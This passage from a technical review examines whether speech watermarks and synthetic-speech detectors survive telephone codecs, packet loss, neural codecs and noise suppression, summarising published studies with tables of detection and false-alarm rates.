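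Training at 16 kbit/s cut the error rate for Opus at that bitrate from 42% to 5%. It also helped with Vorbis, a codec not used in the training. However, it raised the error rate on speech with little or no compression, and listeners rated this version's speech the least natural.

The improvement came mainly from changing the generated speech. Juvela and Wang also trained a detector on the same compressed speech without adapting the generator to it. For Opus at 16 kbit/s, that detector had an error rate of 41%, compared with 10.5% when the generator and detector trained together on all the bitrates.

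Training at the wrong bitrate can make detection worse. A version trained only at 64 kbit/s had a 90% error rate on Opus at 16 kbit/s. An error rate above 50% means the scores had reversed, so human speech tended to look more heavily marked than the marked speech. A version trained only at 32 kbit/s had a 15% error rate on uncompressed speech. Juvela and Wang mention that this kind of training can be unstable, so these results may be partly due to failed training runs.

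The version that O'Reilly and colleagues tested was instead trained through DAC, a neural codec. In Juvela and Wang's tests, that version had an error rate of 0.7% with Opus at 32 kbit/s and 32% at 16 kbit/s. O'Reilly and colleagues used 24 kbit/s, between those two bitrates, and found the watermark in 79% of clips.

Juvela's 2026 experiments show that training a watermark to survive one kind of damage can make it more vulnerable to another. A new watermark trained without any codec had a detection rate of 59% after Opus at 32 kbit/s and 99% after the 4,000 Hz filter. When Juvela trained it with Mimi and SNAC, two neural codecs that compress speech to about 1 kbit/s, detection rose to 92% after Opus but fell to 69% after the filter. A watermark for telephone calls probably needs to be trained with both compression and telephone filtering.

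The same training is possible in principle with AMR or EVS. Juvela and Wang say that using a wider range of speech codecs is feasible, but that they left these out because they need extra software libraries and licences. They wanted other researchers to be able to repeat the work easily.

### Codecs that model the voice

G.711 should do fairly little damage to a watermark that sits within the telephone band. Its rounding adds noise roughly 38 decibels weaker than the speech. *CochlearMark* (Liu, Nikolic and Cernak, 2026) measured AudioSeal's watermark at 27.5 decibels below the speech and WavMark's at 36.7. The rounding noise is therefore about 10 decibels weaker than AudioSeal's watermark and about as strong as WavMark's. A detector that combines thousands of samples can detect a watermark even when the noise is equally strong, so the narrow frequency range of a G.711 line is probably a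 greater danger than the rounding.

Liu, Nikolic and Cernak designed CochlearMark to use frequencies between 300 and 2,500 Hz, which fit inside that range. They tested it with many edits, including resampling to 8,000 samples a second and the rounding rule that North American G.711 uses. They report that it survived most signal edits about as well as the other watermarks they tested. But they applied the edits one at a time, and a G.711 call combines the lower sampling rate with the rounding.

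Robustness to MP3 or AAC is weak evidence that a watermark can withstand AMR, because AMR encodes sound differently. MP3 and AAC split sound into many frequency components and store the strength of each with varying precision. At 64 kbit/s, a small change to a loud component has a good chance of surviving. AMR represents the shape of the mouth in each frame with a filter that has only ten adjustable values, enough for about five resonances between 0 and 4,000 Hz.

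Looney and Gaubitch's watermark, by contrast, raises and lowers 63 separate bands in almost the same frequency range. AMR's ten values cannot describe 63 independent changes, so the pattern can survive only if the pulses that represent the buzz of the vocal cords happen to preserve it. Fewer combinations of pulses are available at AMR's lower bitrates.

*Q-BWE* (2026), a study of restoring high frequencies to telephone speech, provides some indirect evidence. It compared G.711 with real AMR encoding at 4.75 and 12.2 kbit/s. Results stayed fairly stable with G.711, and most of the degradation came from AMR. Training on speech from these codecs improved some scores but left a severe mismatch between the waveforms. The study did not test watermarks, but a watermark that depends on fine details of the waveform would have to survive the same mismatch.

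The closest direct test is Looney and Gaubitch's call-centre experiment, which reduced speech to 8,000 samples a second and then compressed it with Opus at 8 kbit/s. At this low bitrate Opus models the voice, as AMR does, although the two codecs differ in detail. Looney and Gaubitch work for Pindrop, which would benefit from a watermark that works in call centres, but they report unfavourable results for the basic method.

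This test used a stronger watermark, at 3 decibels instead of 1. Even so, the equal error rate on a single 20-millisecond frame was 37.2% with the codec, compared with 27.7% for the weaker watermark without it.

That comparison understates the damage. If the scores follow a bell curve, tripling the strength should have cut the error rate from 27.7% to about 4%. An error rate of 37.2% implies that the codec removed about four fifths of the separation between marked and unmarked speech. A detector would need roughly 30 times as much speech to make up for that by averaging. Even so, a stronger watermark and a few seconds of speech might be enough. With the 3-decibel watermark, averaging about 90 independent frames, or 1.8 seconds of speech, would reduce the error rate to 0.1%, though real speech would need more.

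The small neural network again had a lower error rate than the plain average, by 59% over ten frames and 86% over thirty. Looney and Gaubitch trained the network on 4,620 recordings and tested it on 1,680 others, but both sets had gone through Opus at 8 kbit/s. A call centre that receives AMR from one caller and EVS from the next could not match its detector to the codec as easily. It is not known whether the network would still beat the average with a codec it was not trained on.

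Results from other designs suggest that low bitrates are a widespread problem. In *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), for instance, the detection rate was 98% after G.711 but 8% or less after codecs at 48 kbit/s and below.

In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a watermark that contains a complete digital signature, which anyone can check with the signer's public key. They marked 72 simulated emergency calls at 8,000 samples a second, placed the main pattern between 345 and 3,618 Hz, and verified all 72 under each of eight conditions. Using speech at that sampling rate does not necessarily make the experiment a test of a telephone line.

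Four of those conditions could hardly have damaged the watermark. One left the sound unchanged, and another used FLAC, which is lossless. A third removed frequencies above 8,000 Hz and a fourth converted the speech to 16,000 samples a second and back, but these calls contained nothing above 4,000 Hz. The others were two amounts of cropping, plus MP3 and Vorbis at 128 kbit/s, about ten times the usual AMR-WB bitrate.

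A signature is also a lot of data for a low-bitrate call to carry. With error correction, Yang and colleagues' standard version carries 1,160 bits and needs at least 4.1 seconds of sound. In their wider tests, they report that the watermark survives codecs at 96 or 128 kbit/s and above. It could suit a published recording, but nothing in those results suggests that it would survive AMR.

### Lost packets and lost timing

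Packet loss removes part of a watermark and can disrupt the timing that a detector relies on to read the rest.

When a watermark repeats throughout the speech, losing parts of it to dropped packets does far less harm than a low-bitrate codec. Suppose the network loses a share p of the frames and the replacement frames contain only noise. The average detection score then falls to (1 − p) times its former value, so the detector needs 1/(1 − p)² times as much speech for the same reliability. That is about 11% more speech at 5% loss and about 56% more at 20% loss.

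Detection also depends on how the receiver fills the gaps left by lost packets. Looney and Gaubitch put the same sequence into every frame, so a decoder that repeats the last good frame should repeat their watermark too, with little harm to detection. If the pattern changes from frame to frame, the repeated frame contains the wrong part of the pattern, and the detector counts it as noise or as evidence against the watermark.

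*Q-BWE* reports that, with 3% and 5% of 20-millisecond frames missing, repeating earlier speech gave better estimated listening quality than leaving silence, but silence sometimes matched the original waveform more closely. Phone makers design concealment of lost frames for listeners, so they would sensibly choose repetition even if silence made watermarks easier to detect.

Longer patterns are more fragile. WavMark spreads its message over one-second blocks, and a second of speech fills 50 packets. If losses are independent, a block arrives whole about 61% of the time at 1% loss and about 8% of the time at 5% loss. In ten seconds of speech at 5% loss, there is a 55% chance that at least one block is complete. These figures are pessimistic because the detector may still read a block with a small gap, and because real losses tend to come in bursts, which damage fewer blocks for the same overall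 rate.

Watermarks may survive gaps in the audio if nothing else degrades it. O'Reilly and colleagues say that deleting parts of the waveform had virtually no effect on detection, so they omit the figures. Yang and colleagues list packet loss among the conditions that their watermark survives. Liu, Nikolic and Cernak included deletions that imitate packet loss and a 5-millisecond shift.

Timing changes are harder to rule out as a threat to watermarks. When a receiver stretches or shortens speech to cover late packets, it shifts all the audio that follows. If it removes 20 milliseconds from the middle of a WavMark block, the detector's search can line up only one half of the block, because the two halves now need different starting points. Yang and colleagues' optional search can undo a shift of the whole clip by any whole number of samples, but a stretch in the middle of a clip requires different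 corrections before and after it.

O'Reilly and colleagues sped up or slowed down whole clips by random amounts of up to 5%, either letting the pitch change with the speed or keeping it the same.

| Watermark | Detection rate after speed change | Detection rate after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 27% | 100% |
| WavMark | 0% | 44% |
| AudioSeal | 15% | 35% |
| MaskMark | 100% | 100% |
| Collaborative | 100% | 74% |

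Clock drift between two computers shifts audio much less than a 5% speed change does. Over a five-second clip, a drift of 50 parts per million moves the end by a quarter of a millisecond, while the 5% change moves it by a quarter of a second. Drift that small is probably harmless over a few seconds.

The stretching result is more worrying, because AudioSeal and WavMark had perfect scores for compression in the same experiment. A receiver normally stretches only short passages, so the loss on a real call could be much smaller. The evidence on stretching also conflicts. In 2024, Liu, Guo and colleagues reported that AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre generally withstood it, although their tests used larger changes, from 0.7 to 1.5 times normal speed.

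### What nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to report detection and false alarm rates for AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre, SilentCipher or Perth after encoding with AMR, AMR-WB or EVS, the main codecs for mobile calls. New designs are still tested with general audio codecs. For example, *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) used MP3 at 32 kbit/s and AAC at 64 kbit/s as its conventional codecs.

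Tests on live calls also seem to be missing. *CallShield* (2026), for example, is meant for caller authentication, but its robustness figures come from simulated distortions such as echo, pink noise and filtering. A test through a carrier's network would include volume control, noise suppression and any conversion between networks, in whatever order the equipment applies them.

Researchers have done only limited testing of codec chains. Yang and colleagues compressed watermarked recordings repeatedly with MP3 and Vorbis at 128 kbit/s. No published study seems to have tested any of these watermarks on transcoding between AMR-WB and G.711, the ordinary telephone case. There also seems to be no published test that uses a mobile codec at a measured packet loss rate, with the decoder's own concealment switched on and the same detection threshold on every line.

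Testing each step separately cannot fill these gaps. Suppose a watermark is three times as strong as its detector needs, and the codecs on the mobile side and the business line each halve its strength. In a test of either codec alone, the detector finds the watermark 100% of the time. On a call that uses both, the watermark falls to three quarters of the strength needed, and the detector misses it.

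## Do watermarks survive neural codecs and noise suppression?

Neural codecs and modern noise suppressors can remove a watermark and still leave speech that sounds clean. Both use networks trained on many recordings of speech, and both replace some or all of the incoming sound with new sound that fits the patterns those networks learned. AMR also rebuilds speech from a model, but its encoder picks the codes whose output is closest to the original wave. A neural codec may not match the wave at all. According to Juvela, Mimi's developers dropped the goal of matching the wave in this recent neural codec and relied on a second network that learns to tell the codec's output from real speech.

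Chen, Lai and colleagues explain in *Latent-Mark* why faint watermarks disappear in neural codecs. An encoder network turns each short frame of sound into a latent, a list of numbers that describes it. A quantizer replaces the latent with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and a decoder network generates a new wave from those entries. A watermark too quiet to hear usually moves the latent only slightly. If the nearest entry stays the same, the decoder receives identical codes for marked and unmarked speech, so its output carries no watermark.

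Mimi's codes leave little room for extra information. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) describes Mimi as producing 12.5 frames a second, each with eight codes that can take 2,048 values. That makes 88 bits for 80 milliseconds of speech, or 1.1 kbit/s. AMR-WB at 12.65 kbit/s uses 1,012 bits for the same duration.

### Which calls already use neural processing?

Ordinary mobile calls still use conventional codecs. Apple's *ULBC Performance Requirements* (2026), a paper for the mobile standards body 3GPP, lists AMR-WB at 12.65 kbit/s and EVS at 13.2 kbit/s among the common settings for 4G calls.

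Satellite calls will probably be the first to bring neural codecs into phone networks. 3GPP's *Study on Ultra Low Bit rate Speech Codecs* (2025) assumes that a geostationary satellite link can carry only 1 to 3 kbit/s, which is below the 4.75 kbit/s minimum of AMR, the existing 3GPP codec with the lowest rate. According to What the Spec's *What SA#112 decided*, 3GPP approved work on an AI-based codec for satellite calls at a June 2026 meeting. Engineers can therefore start writing the standard, but the meeting left open a legal question about training data.

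Luo, Trehan and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowband Voice Communication Using Streaming Neural Compression*, ran a neural codec at 2.3 kbit/s in real time on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer. An investor news item, *Viasat, Cubic³ and Qualcomm Demo Satellite Voice in Connected Vehicles*, announced satellite calls from cars using Fraunhofer's neural codec NESC, for a trade show in 2026. Both are demonstrations, but a call from a satellite phone to an ordinary one would eventually pass through both a neural codec and AMR-WB or EVS.

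Opus already has a neural method for repairing lost packets, called deep redundancy. *Error-Resilient Semantic Communication for Speech Transmission over Packet-Loss Networks* (2025) explains that the sender includes a very compact description of the speech, produced by a neural network, which the receiver uses to rebuild missing passages. If the description is missing too, another network estimates the missing speech. There seem to be no public figures on how many calling apps use this method. The risk to a watermark is small regardless, because the network replaces only what the connection lost. At 5% packet loss, the ordinary Opus decoder still produces the other 95% of the speech.

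Noise suppression is a more immediate concern. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) describes denoisers as a routine part of voice and video calls, and *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) says denoising is widely used in calls and online meetings. Neither paper gives usage figures. The effect also depends on where the suppressor runs. If it runs only on the microphone's input, speech that a clinic injects directly into the call bypasses it, while speech played through a loudspeaker passes through it along with room noise.

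### Six watermarks under speech enhancement

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, tested AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher, Timbre, Resemble AI's commercial Perth, and AlignMark, a newer research design. They watermarked 200 recordings of read English, each longer than five seconds, ran them through six speech-enhancement programs, and measured detection at a 1% false alarm rate.

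On speech without added noise, four of the programs did little damage to the watermarks. Average detection was 98.0% after Demucs and 99.7% after DeepFilterNet3, which both estimate the clean speech directly from the input. It was 94.2% after SGMSE and 92.8% after FlowSE, which generate a new spectrogram guided by the input but change clean input very little.

GenSE and UniSE removed almost every watermark even without added noise. They convert speech into codes, use a language model to predict the codes of clean speech, and generate a new waveform with a neural codec. Only AlignMark remained detectable, in 28.0% of clips after GenSE and 9.5% after UniSE.

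Noise made the other programs much more destructive. For the results in the table, Zhong and colleagues first added noise 20 decibels below the speech, so the speech had 100 times as much power as the noise.

| Watermark | Noise only | Noise, then Demucs | Noise, then DeepFilterNet3 | Noise, then SGMSE | Noise, then UniSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 60.0% | slightly higher | slightly higher | 4% or less | 1.5% or less |
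| WavMark | 28.0% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 4% or less | 1.5% or less |
| SilentCipher | 10% or less | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4% or less | 1.5% or less |
| Timbre | 98.5% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 19.0% | 1.5% or less |
| Perth | 86.5% | 54.5% | 87.0% | 4% or less | 1.5% or less |
| AlignMark | 99.5% | 73.0% | 99.5% | mostly intact | 9.5% |

Noise causes SGMSE to rebuild the whole spectrogram. Timbre and Perth put most of their watermark near the strongest parts of the voice, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the loss of these watermarks mainly to SGMSE rebuilding those parts. AlignMark's watermark is stronger and follows the voice's frequencies more closely, so SGMSE tends to rebuild it along with the voice.

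These results are fairly reassuring for injected speech, which has no room noise added after the watermark. A direct denoiser such as DeepFilterNet3 would probably damage the watermark less than a low-bitrate codec on the same call. The watermark is at greater risk when the speech is played from a loudspeaker in a noisy room. The test used steady artificial noise and audio sampled at 16 kHz, so it doesn't show how a denoiser affects watermarks in café noise or on a narrowband line.

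The amount of noise helps explain why other tests look worse. Chernin and Fetaya added noise only 5 decibels below the speech before applying the FRCRN denoiser. They report F1, which falls when a detector misses watermarks or raises false alarms. If half the clips were marked and false alarms stayed at 1%, their scores correspond to detection rates of about 4% for AudioSeal, 28% for Timbre and 77% for AWARE. O'Reilly and colleagues had also found that denoising removed most watermarks, but Zhong and colleagues say that test added noise and used a denoiser that works with codes, as GenSE and UniSE do.

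### What repeated neural coding does

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* presents DeltaMark, a watermark added to a neural codec's latents, the numbers the codec uses to describe speech. The embedder runs the speech through EnCodec's encoder, adds a pattern to the latents, and decodes the result into sound. The pattern depends only on the 16-bit message, so all recordings with the same message get the same pattern.

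The test used 2,000 clips and kept each detector's threshold fixed throughout. The table gives detection rates, with false alarm rates in brackets.

| EnCodec processing | DeltaMark | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 kbit/s, once | 99.9% (2.2%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| 24 kbit/s, twice | 98.5% (2.3%) | 88.4% (0.1%) |
| 24 kbit/s, four times | 89.3% (2.8%) | 11.2% (0%) |
| 6 kbit/s, once | 92.5% (1.5%) | 60.5% (3.0%) |
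| 3 kbit/s, once | 54.6% (1.3%) | 41.5% (5.3%) |
| 1.5 kbit/s, once | 7.3% (1.4%) | 26.9% (7.6%) |

WavMark's detector found nothing under any of these conditions.

DeltaMark survives because it learned to use changes that EnCodec preserves. After one pass at 24 kbit/s, about 46% of its pattern remained in the latents, compared with 24% of a random pattern of equal strength. A version trained without EnCodec as a distortion did nearly as well, with 87.0% detection after four passes, so most of the benefit comes from placing the watermark in the latents.

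DeltaMark does badly at the 1 to 3 kbit/s that 3GPP is considering for satellites, although its developers tested it with EnCodec and not a codec designed for those rates. After one pass through EnCodec at 3 kbit/s, the detector both found the watermark and read all 16 bits in only 4.1% of clips. After four passes at 24 kbit/s, it did both in 24.6% of clips. The single passes at low bitrates are more relevant to telephony, because an ordinary call would not go through EnCodec four times.

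DeltaMark has other drawbacks. Detection fell to 6.9% after speech passed through TiCodec, another neural codec. White noise raised the false alarm rate to 15.1%. DeltaMark's PESQ score for sound quality was 3.32, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal. Much of that loss comes from EnCodec itself, since speech passed through the same encoder and decoder without a watermark scored 3.89.

### When human speech looks watermarked

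In the table, AudioSeal's false alarm rate rises as the bitrate falls. A neural codec on the line also changes human callers' voices, and some of those changes raise AudioSeal's detection score.

Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect with repeated coding. They set AudioSeal's threshold so that the detector flagged at most 1% of unmarked speech, then passed marked and unmarked speech through EnCodec eight times at 6 kbit/s. The detector then flagged 82.3% of the marked clips, but also 75.3% of the unmarked ones.

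Suppose the bank from the earlier example receives 10,000 calls in this condition, of which 100 are synthetic and come from a generator with AudioSeal. The detector flags about 82 synthetic calls and 7,455 human ones. Only 1.1% of flagged calls are synthetic, compared with 1% of all calls, so a flag provides almost no information about whether a call is synthetic.

AudioSeal's detection rate fell to 0.2% after one pass through Mimi, then rose to 22.5% after eight because of the same effect, not because the watermark had returned. Each pass raised the scores of all speech, so after eight passes the detector also flagged 10.5% of unmarked clips.

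Lee and colleagues do not establish why the scores rise. AudioSeal's watermark comes from a network similar in design to EnCodec's, so one possible explanation is that the codec's artefacts resemble the watermark. A call would normally involve far fewer than eight passes. But even after a single pass at 1.5 kbit/s, the false alarm rate in the DeltaMark study was 7.6%, which would mean about 750 false alarms among the bank's 9,900 human callers.

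Tests that reset the threshold for every codec, as Juvela's do, can't reveal this problem.

### Training with neural codecs

The most direct fix is to include neural codecs in the distortions used for training. Juvela trained the same watermark seven times: once without a codec, five times with one neural codec each, and once with both Mimi and SNAC. The table compares four of these versions with AudioSeal. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detection rate near 1% is no better than chance.

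| Processing before detection | Trained with EnCodec | Trained with Mimi | Trained with SNAC | Trained with both Mimi and SNAC | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 99.7% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.9% | 62.7% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbit/s | 1.1% | 96.7% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| SNAC, 0.98 kbit/s | 0.9% | 2.3% | 96.8% | 80.0% | 1.0% |
| NanoCodec, 1.89 kbit/s | 1.9% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 77.2% | 0.9% |
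| Two random neural codecs in a row | 14.4% | 32.7% | 44.3% | 50.9% | 7.2% |

Training with EnCodec produced a watermark that works almost exclusively on audio that has passed through EnCodec. The detector missed it in 79% of unprocessed clips. Mimi and SNAC work better for training, probably because their very low bitrates force the watermark into features of speech that other codecs also keep. However, a watermark trained with Mimi alone is almost always lost when the audio passes through SNAC.

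Training on both Mimi and SNAC gave the best coverage, including 77.2% detection after NanoCodec, which was not used in training. Listeners rated the watermarked speech about as good as the original. But detection on each of the two codecs was worse than with the version trained on that codec alone, and Juvela suggests the two codecs may push the watermark in conflicting directions. After three random neural codecs, detection was 21.9%.

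Chernin and Fetaya's CRAW starts from Timbre and trains it with one neural codec, FACodec, along with filtering, noise and other distortions. Its detection rate, converted from F1 as before, was about 98% after EnCodec at 6 kbit/s and 71% after TiCodec, neither of which was used in training. The best result from five competing watermarks on any neural codec was about 15%. With noise at 5 decibels followed by FRCRN noise suppression, CRAW's detection rate was about 99%.

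Adding the new distortions made the watermark more robust but lowered sound quality, as measured by PESQ, from 4.02 to 3.06. Chernin and Fetaya recovered most of the loss by letting the detector give more weight to some moments than others, and by removing the watermark from the 10% of the spectrogram where it lowered the score most. This weakened the watermark again, so they repeated each of its ten message bits three times. Repetition worked better than more elaborate error-correcting codes because neural codecs spread errors fairly evenly across the message.

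CRAW is awkward for live conversation because the published method needs a finished clip, and choosing where to remove the watermark raises the average processing time from 21 to 171 milliseconds per clip. In Lee and colleagues' tests with other codecs, four passes through Mimi removed CRAW's watermark, and eight passes through EnCodec left it with a detection rate of 38.8%.

### Watermarks in a codec's latents

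Several other designs, like DeltaMark, hide the watermark in features that a neural codec needs to rebuild the voice. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) uses SpeechTokenizer, a codec that encodes speech in eight layers, and puts a 16-bit message into every layer. Its bit accuracy was 98% after EnCodec at 6 kbit/s, compared with 61% for AudioSeal. After WavTokenizer, which has only one layer of codes, NeuMark's accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing. Its sound quality also depends on SpeechTokenizer, because that codec's decoder produces all the marked speech.

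Latent-Mark avoids that by adjusting the original wave in 150 small steps until the latents shift in a chosen direction. Chen, Lai and colleagues found the watermark in 80.8% of English speech clips after SNAC, compared with 5.0% for AudioSeal. They also tried adjusting the wave for several codecs at once, to cover more of them. Success on a codec outside the group was about 20 percentage points higher when the group included similar designs than when it included very different ones.

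Latent-Mark looks less suitable for the telephone. A 4,000 Hz low-pass filter, which removes no more of the signal than a narrowband phone line does, reduced its detection rate on the same speech collection to 75.8%, while AudioSeal's stayed at 100%. Latent-Mark also optimises each recording separately, which would be difficult during a conversation.

In AlignMark, Li and colleagues use SpeechTokenizer to make a second, slightly altered version of the speech that contains the message, then blend it into the original. The added sound resembles the voice, so it can be stronger before listeners notice it. Bit accuracy was 99% after EnCodec. After noise at 10 decibels and a denoiser, it was 92%, compared with 67% for AudioSeal. The extra strength explains why AlignMark did best in Zhong and colleagues' test, but UniSE, which regenerates the voice from codes, still removed the watermark.

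### Watermarks in generated tokens

Some speech generators work like text generators but choose a codec's codes, called tokens, instead of words. The provider can hide a watermark in those choices by using a secret key to make some tokens slightly more likely at each moment. A detector with the key then checks whether the speech contains more of those tokens than chance would produce.

The detector receives sound, however, and must encode it back into tokens. Some tokens change in the process even when nobody has altered the audio, and each further codec changes more. Lee and colleagues designed a watermark called Redwing to withstand these changes. They encoded, decoded and re-encoded 20 hours of speech and counted how often each token replaced another. Redwing gives similar values to tokens that often replace each other, so a substitution usually leaves most of the watermark in place.

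Redwing was tested on 600 spoken answers from Moshi, a conversational model that uses Mimi's tokens. After eight passes through Mimi, the detector found Redwing in 80.7% of answers, compared with 8.3% for an earlier token watermark that does not account for token substitutions. The false alarm rate stayed at 0.5%. After eight passes through EnCodec, SpeechTokenizer or SNAC, the detector found Redwing in 77.5% to 93.0% of answers. CRAW did better than Redwing after the 16 kHz version of the DAC codec, with a detection rate of 47.7%.

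Short answers cause many of the failures. Of the 116 answers the detector missed after eight Mimi passes, 72 lasted four seconds or less. Many turns in a telephone conversation are shorter than that, so a detector would have to combine several turns.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Redwing's detector has to divide the sound into the same 80-millisecond frames as the generator did. It can correct a shift of one or two whole frames, but a shift of part of a frame, a change of speed or a cropped recording removes most of the watermark. A phone call delays speech by an arbitrary amount, and the receiver may stretch it to cover late packets, so the frames would rarely line up. Lee and colleagues suggest encoding the sound from several starting points within a frame. They have not tested this, and it would not correct changes of speed.

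*MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) uses tokens to carry a 12-bit message. It groups tokens by similarity and by which ones codecs tend to confuse, and recovers 97.3% of the bits correctly from unmodified audio. Its detector also searches for the right alignment, but it checks for a message the verifier specifies in advance, and in the tests it could be given the type of processing applied to the audio. A bank receiving an unfamiliar call would not know the message or the call's route.

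Lee and colleagues propose combining a token watermark with one added to the finished sound. AudioSeal and similar designs tolerate shifts and cropping, while Redwing tolerates repeated neural coding, so each could work where the other fails. Nobody seems to have measured whether the two interfere with each other, or how many false alarms they would produce together on a phone line.

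## What do codecs and packet loss do to synthetic-speech detectors?

A bank can run a synthetic-speech detector on any caller, but the detector can only work if some trace of synthesis survives the call. Detectors can work surprisingly well despite telephone codecs and lost packets if they were trained on audio affected by them, but they often perform poorly otherwise.

### From sound to a score

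Most current detectors combine a large pretrained speech model, such as XLS-R, with a small classifier. The speech model learned from a huge collection of unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of speech from the sound around them. The classifier learns from examples labelled human or synthetic.

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) describes a typical detector built on the speech model XLS-R. Each layer of XLS-R turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into 1,024 numbers, called features, so a four-second clip becomes about 200 rows of features per layer. The detector learns a weight for each layer, adds the layers' weighted outputs together, keeps the largest value of each feature over the clip, and computes one score for "human" and one for "synthetic".

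Pretraining seems to help detectors a great deal on telephone speech. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) compares AASIST, a small network that works directly on the waveform, with a version that gets its features from a pretrained model. Each had an equal error rate (EER) below 1% on clean speech. On speech sent through telephone systems, AASIST's EER rose to 8.15%, while the pretrained version's was 0.84%.

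The classifier will use anything that separates the two groups of training examples, including accidents of how researchers collected them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the human clips in their detection challenge had long silences at the start and end, and the text-to-speech clips didn't. When the organisers cut out the silences, the ten best detectors did substantially worse. A detector that relies on these silences will be of little use on a live call.

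### Which traces fit through a telephone line

Genuine traces of synthesis often come from the generator's last stage, a network that expands a coarse description of the speech into thousands of samples a second, usually in several steps. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) explains that these steps can overlap unevenly, leaving narrow tones and copies of lower frequencies that are unrelated to the voice. If one step starts from 3,000 values a second, its unevenness repeats at that rate and can leave faint tones at 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 Hz. A wideband call keeps the lowest two of these tones, and a narrowband call keeps only the lowest.

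*GRIDEX* (2026) lists other traces: blurred boundaries between vowels and consonants, weak upper resonances, and too little noise-like detail in the pauses. Some of these fall inside the telephone band. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) searches for persistent peaks from 1,000 to 7,950 Hz. A narrowband call covers only part of that range.

Several experiments suggest that detectors rely heavily on the part of the audio that a phone call removes. Salvi, Balcha and colleagues had earlier found the most useful evidence above 6,000 Hz, where their recordings contained background noise and no words. In *Listening Between the Lines* (2024), they separated the noise from the voice and trained a detector on each. The noise detector was more accurate, but MP3 compression cut its accuracy by 15% and hardly changed the voice detector's.

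*What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) reports tests that muted one frequency band at a time. The effect depended on the detector and the kind of fake. In one set of tests, muting 7,200 to 8,000 Hz, a band that even wideband calls don't carry, raised an XLS-R detector's equal error rate from 9.5% to 26.2%. In another set, on fake speech, the XLS-R detector relied entirely on the frequencies of the voice, and two detectors built on an audio language model improved slightly without the top band.

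Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors with filters, noise and codecs. Three pretrained models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper, performed better with high frequencies removed than with low ones removed. Two older designs based on spectrum measurements showed the opposite pattern. The three pretrained models therefore seem to depend on low frequencies, which is good news for telephone use. Li and colleagues interpret the damage from removing low frequencies as a sign that many detectors depend on high ones, which is the reverse of what that damage indicates.

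### Real telephone lines

The ASVspoof 2021 challenge is still one of the best tests of how a telephone line affects detectors, because the organisers placed real calls. They sent human and synthetic clips through an internet phone system using two versions of G.711, the wideband codec G.722, GSM at 13 kbit/s (an older mobile codec) and Opus at about 16 kbit/s. They also called from a smartphone in Spain through the public telephone network, where the speech may have passed through several unknown codecs. A seventh test condition used no codec. The 54 teams were given only clean recordings for training, but they were allowed to simulate codecs themselves.

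The ten best detectors made fewer serious errors on wideband than on narrowband speech, and did worst on GSM and the public telephone network. Distance made little difference, with similar results on a local network and on connections from France to Italy and Singapore.

Detection worsened far more for some synthetic voices than for others. For one voice-conversion method, the median error score was about 0.4 without a codec, on a scale where 1 means a useless detector. It rose to about 0.7 after GSM coding and to more than 0.8 over the public telephone network. An average over many generators can therefore hide one that becomes almost undetectable on a bad line.

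### Six codecs and five loss rates

The 2025 benchmark by Shi and colleagues covers newer mobile codecs and controls the packet loss. They put 2,000 human and 2,000 synthetic clips through AMR-WB, EVS, Opus, Speex, SILK and IVAS (a recent mobile codec for spatial sound), with up to 20% packet loss. Compression without any packet loss raised the equal error rate by an average of 5.3 percentage points for three existing detectors trained on clean speech, and by 2.3 points for three new detectors. Retraining on coded speech with lost packets nearly eliminated this increase.

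*Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with more detectors, all trained on coded speech. The table gives their equal error rates, averaged over the six codecs.

| Detector | No codec | 0% loss | 1% loss | 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' best version | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.34% |
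| AASIST | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.38% | 0.77% |
| RawNet2 | 0.63% | 0.44% | 0.46% | 0.53% | 0.72% | 1.35% |
| LCNN | 0.63% | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.94% | 1.12% | 1.43% |

Packet loss of 5% hardly changes the error rate here, and even at 20% loss the rate stays below 1.5%. AASIST and RawNet2 did slightly worse on clean speech than on coded speech because their training data no longer included clean speech.

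These rates are better than can be expected on real calls, because the training and test clips came from the same collections and the same 36 generators. The detectors had therefore already been trained on speech from every generator in the test. The experiment does show that synthetic speech can remain detectable after wideband coding and packet loss, but it did not test speech from new generators under those conditions.

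EVS gave the highest error rate for the new detector, 0.63% averaged over its versions and the loss rates, followed by Speex (0.60%), AMR-WB (0.58%), IVAS (0.50%), SILK (0.47%) and Opus (0.29%). Shi and colleagues suggest that voice models and loss concealment smooth away the anomalies. A voice model drops any anomaly it cannot represent, and concealment removes any in the frames it replaces. Opus can also code frequency components directly, which may preserve more detail.

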